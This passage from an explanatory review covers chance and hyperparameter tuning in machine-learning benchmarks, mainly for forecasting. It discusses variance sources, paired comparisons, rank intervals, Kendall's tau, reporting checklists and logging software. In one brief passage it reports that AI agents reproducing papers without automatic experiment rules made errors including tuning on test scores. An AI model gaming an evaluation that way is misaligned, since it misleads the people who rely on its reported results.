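A gap between two methods can persist at every budget and still be due to chance. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured how much different sources of chance affect a model's score. They used five tasks involving images, text and proteins, and varied one source at a time:

| Source | How they varied it | Variance of the score |
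|---|---|---|
| Choice of data | 200 resamples of the dataset | Largest |
| Initial weights | 200 seeds | Usually less than half of that from the data |
| Order of training examples | 200 seeds | Similar to initial weights |
| Hyperparameter search | 20 separate searches of up to 200 trials, for each of three search methods | Similar to initial weights, on average |

None of the tasks was forecasting, where choosing data means choosing series and dates. The sources also interact, so adding their variances does not give the total variance.

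Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict this in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*. They trained ten algorithms to control robots and play video games, and hyperparameters caused more variation than seeds in 92 percent of the combinations of algorithm and dataset. But they compared good and bad settings alike, whereas Bouthillier and colleagues compared the winners of long searches. Among the best quarter of settings, Omi and colleagues found that hyperparameters and seeds mattered about equally. Extra seeds are therefore a poor substitute for more tuning after a short search, but become more useful once the search has found a region of good settings.

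A stable ranking may also take more trials than a good score. On the robotics tasks, most of the improvement came in the first 25 to 50 of 200 trials, but the order of the algorithms took longer to settle. On the video games, however, the order was mostly stable after 10 to 25 trials, while the scores kept improving.

### Seeds, repeated searches and pairs

Many studies tune once and then train the chosen setting with several seeds. This does not show how the result would change if the search had picked a different setting. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one run's score and $\rho$ is the correlation between runs that share a setting, the average of $k$ runs has the variance

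$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}+\frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\,\sigma^2$$

The second term does not shrink as $k$ grows. With $\rho=0.1$, the average of 100 runs is about as precise as the average of nine runs that each had their own search. In Bouthillier and colleagues' experiments, averaging runs that differed only in their initial weights was never more precise than averaging about two full repetitions, however many seeds they used. When the runs also varied the data and every other source except the search, their average was as precise as that of between 2 and 100 full repetitions, depending on the task.

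Comparing two methods in pairs, under the same conditions, is more precise because conditions that are hard for both cancel out. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend running both methods on the same data splits and counting how often A beats B. They call A better if the confidence interval for this share lies entirely above 50 percent and extends above 75 percent. If A wins 40 of 50 pairs, the 95 percent interval is about 69 to 91 percent, so A counts as better. In their simulations, this rule missed about 30 percent of real improvements and raised false alarms in about 5 percent of cases, while comparing single runs missed about 75 percent and raised false alarms in about 10 percent. Forecasters can form pairs from the same series and forecast origins, but overlapping forecasts do not count as separate pairs.

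A method's win on one dataset is weak evidence that it will win on others. When Omi and colleagues picked 10 of their 57 robotics datasets at random, the winner differed from the overall winner 25 percent of the time. With 20 datasets, this fell to 15 percent. Researchers can express this uncertainty with a rank interval. They redraw the datasets many times with replacement, rank the methods each time, and report the range that contains, say, 95 percent of a method's ranks.

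Related datasets, such as the four ETT sets, should stay together in each redraw, or the interval will be too narrow. Huang and colleagues grouped their forecasting tasks into 29 blocks by source to check their ranking of search methods, and the same method still ranked first.

This kind of rank interval leaves out the variation from tuning, because every redraw uses the same tuned models. To include it, researchers can also redraw each method's trials and select the one with the lowest validation error each time. This requires test scores for all the trials, as in the corrected best-of-n curve.

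### Changing one choice at a time

The most direct way to find out whether a choice determines a ranking is to change only that choice. Islam and Mohammed (2026) did this with evaluation choices, not tuning, in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*. They used the monthly spending of 1,887 business customers on a marketplace for technical repairs to compare 24 methods, six of them pretrained forecasters, and a simple reference.

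Islam and Mohammed tracked how the company's own forecasting method ranked. This method adjusts last year's value for the same month by recent momentum. For total spending, it came second of 19 methods, and none was significantly better. For individual customers, it came 23rd of 25, and 19 methods were significantly better. The two comparisons also differed in their methods, forecast origins and error measures, so they checked each difference. When both comparisons used the same 19 methods and origins, the company's method was still second for total spending and came 17th for individual customers.

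The likely reason is that individual ups and downs cancel out in the total, leaving a smooth seasonal series that almost any method can forecast. The results of splitting the customers into more groups support this explanation. By average rank, the company's method came fifth with all customers in one group, 12th with five groups and 17th with 625.

Islam and Mohammed repeated the test on public Walmart sales data with seven simple methods. A method like the company's came first for total sales and last for individual products in individual stores. When they added five pretrained forecasters, it came second of 12 for total sales and was still last for individual products. On Australian tourism data, where the individual series are already fairly smooth, it again came first for the total and last for the individual series, but only one of the six other methods was significantly better on those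 series.

How much an evaluation choice affects the ranking can also depend on the dataset. On the marketplace data, ranking the methods by their prediction intervals instead of their single-value forecasts changed the order drastically, with a correlation of only 0.39 between the two rankings. On the Walmart data, the correlation was 0.89.

The same design would work for tuning. Researchers could keep the data, methods and test dates fixed and rank the methods with default settings, after 10 tuning trials and after 40, or once with a fixed lookback and once with a tuned one. They could measure how closely two rankings agree with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the number of pairs of methods in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. With five methods there are ten pairs, so if two pairs switch, $\tau$ is $(8-2)/10=0.6$. They should also report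 whether the winner changed, since a switch between first and second place matters more to most readers than one between ninth and tenth.

Islam and Mohammed also measured how much their company gains from choosing methods by rolling-origin validation. For each customer, the company's system averages the three methods with the lowest validation errors. This achieved 55 percent of the improvement over the company's usual method that the best single method, chosen with hindsight, would have achieved. Using one good neural network for nearly every customer achieved 52 percent, so choosing separately for each customer added little. A study of tuning could calculate its own percentage in the same way, with default settings as the starting point and the setting with the lowest test error as the ideal.

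### Records that others can check

All these analyses depend on a complete log. *TSFLAB* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes software that keeps one automatically. The software is a shared set of models, datasets and tools for AI agents that do forecasting research, but its record-keeping would suit human researchers too.

Researchers can limit runs, elapsed time or GPU hours, and the software counts every attempt against the limit. By default, it gives search runs only validation scores. It records each run's full configuration, results and timing, along with a code that identifies the data and the training and evaluation settings. It ranks methods only if they followed the same protocol, and reports how many seeds each method had and how much their results varied.

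In a small trial of method development, an agent could train at most 12 models in 90 minutes and used validation data to choose one. The software then tested the chosen model once.

Automatic rules seem to help. Shen and colleagues had agents reproduce published papers, and reviewers accepted all 12 attempts made with the full software. Reviewers accepted only 5 of 12 attempts made without the part that runs the experiments, and the errors included tuning on test scores.

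Such a log cannot show tuning done before it began. In a comparison of eight methods on new data, each ran with a single seed and the architecture settings from its original paper or code. The records show that all eight had the same training rules, but not how much tuning had gone into those settings.

### What should a study report?

In *Show Your Work*, Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen language-processing papers from a 2018 conference. Of these, 74 percent reported at least some of the best hyperparameters, but only 10 percent reported the number of trials and 8 percent the ranges searched. Readers could therefore often copy the best settings but could rarely tell how much tuning had gone into finding them.

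A forecasting study could report the following:

| Item | Reason |
|---|---|
| Range and scale of every hyperparameter, for each method | Shows whether the search could have found a good setting |
| Number of trials, including failed and abandoned ones | Reveals unequal effort and allows corrections for luck |
| Running time and hardware | Allows readers to compare methods by computing time |
| Validation error of every trial | Allows best-of-n curves for smaller budgets |
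| Error measure and forecast origins used for selection | The same trials can produce a different winner under another rule |
| Chosen settings | Allows others to repeat the final run |
| Test errors by dataset, horizon and seed | Allows paired comparisons, rank intervals and checks that leave out one dataset |
| Results copied from other papers | Their tuning followed different rules |
| Scoring code | Allows others to find mistakes |

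In Islam and Mohammed's first analysis, a scaling error in the scoring code made the company's selection system look much worse than using no selection at all. They had divided the system's errors by a smaller number than they used for the other methods' errors. Correcting this reversed the conclusion.

### What if this costs too much?

Researchers can report most of the items in the table with almost no extra work, because they already have the information. Repeating the searches, however, takes a lot of computing time. For 100 repetitions, Bouthillier and colleagues needed 1,070 hours with a new search each time, but only 21 hours with one search followed by runs that varied everything else. The single-search method is less accurate, but much better than varying only the initial weights.

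Trials from the search can also replace some of the extra seeds. Omi and colleagues averaged the scores of the best quarter of settings for each algorithm and compared the resulting rankings with those from separate runs with new seeds. Kendall's $\tau$ between the two sets of rankings was 0.94 or 0.83, depending on how they summarised the scores. This worked with about 200 trials per search, but with 20 trials the best quarter would contain only five settings.

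A researcher with a small tuning budget can give most of it to the baselines. Dodge and colleagues point out that if the method with the smaller budget wins, giving it more tuning would not change the conclusion. The grid operator could give the linear model 400 trials, which take less than seven hours, and the transformer only 10. If the transformer still has the lower test error, its lead does not come from a longer search. If it loses, the comparison is inconclusive, because the transformer might have needed more trials.

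Researchers may also be able to estimate what a longer search would find. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025) derives a formula for how the best score from random search improves once the search reaches the region around the best setting. In its three examples, with language models and image classification, the formula began to apply after one or two trials. Nobody appears to have tested it on forecasting models, where a short validation period may make the scores too noisy to extrapolate.
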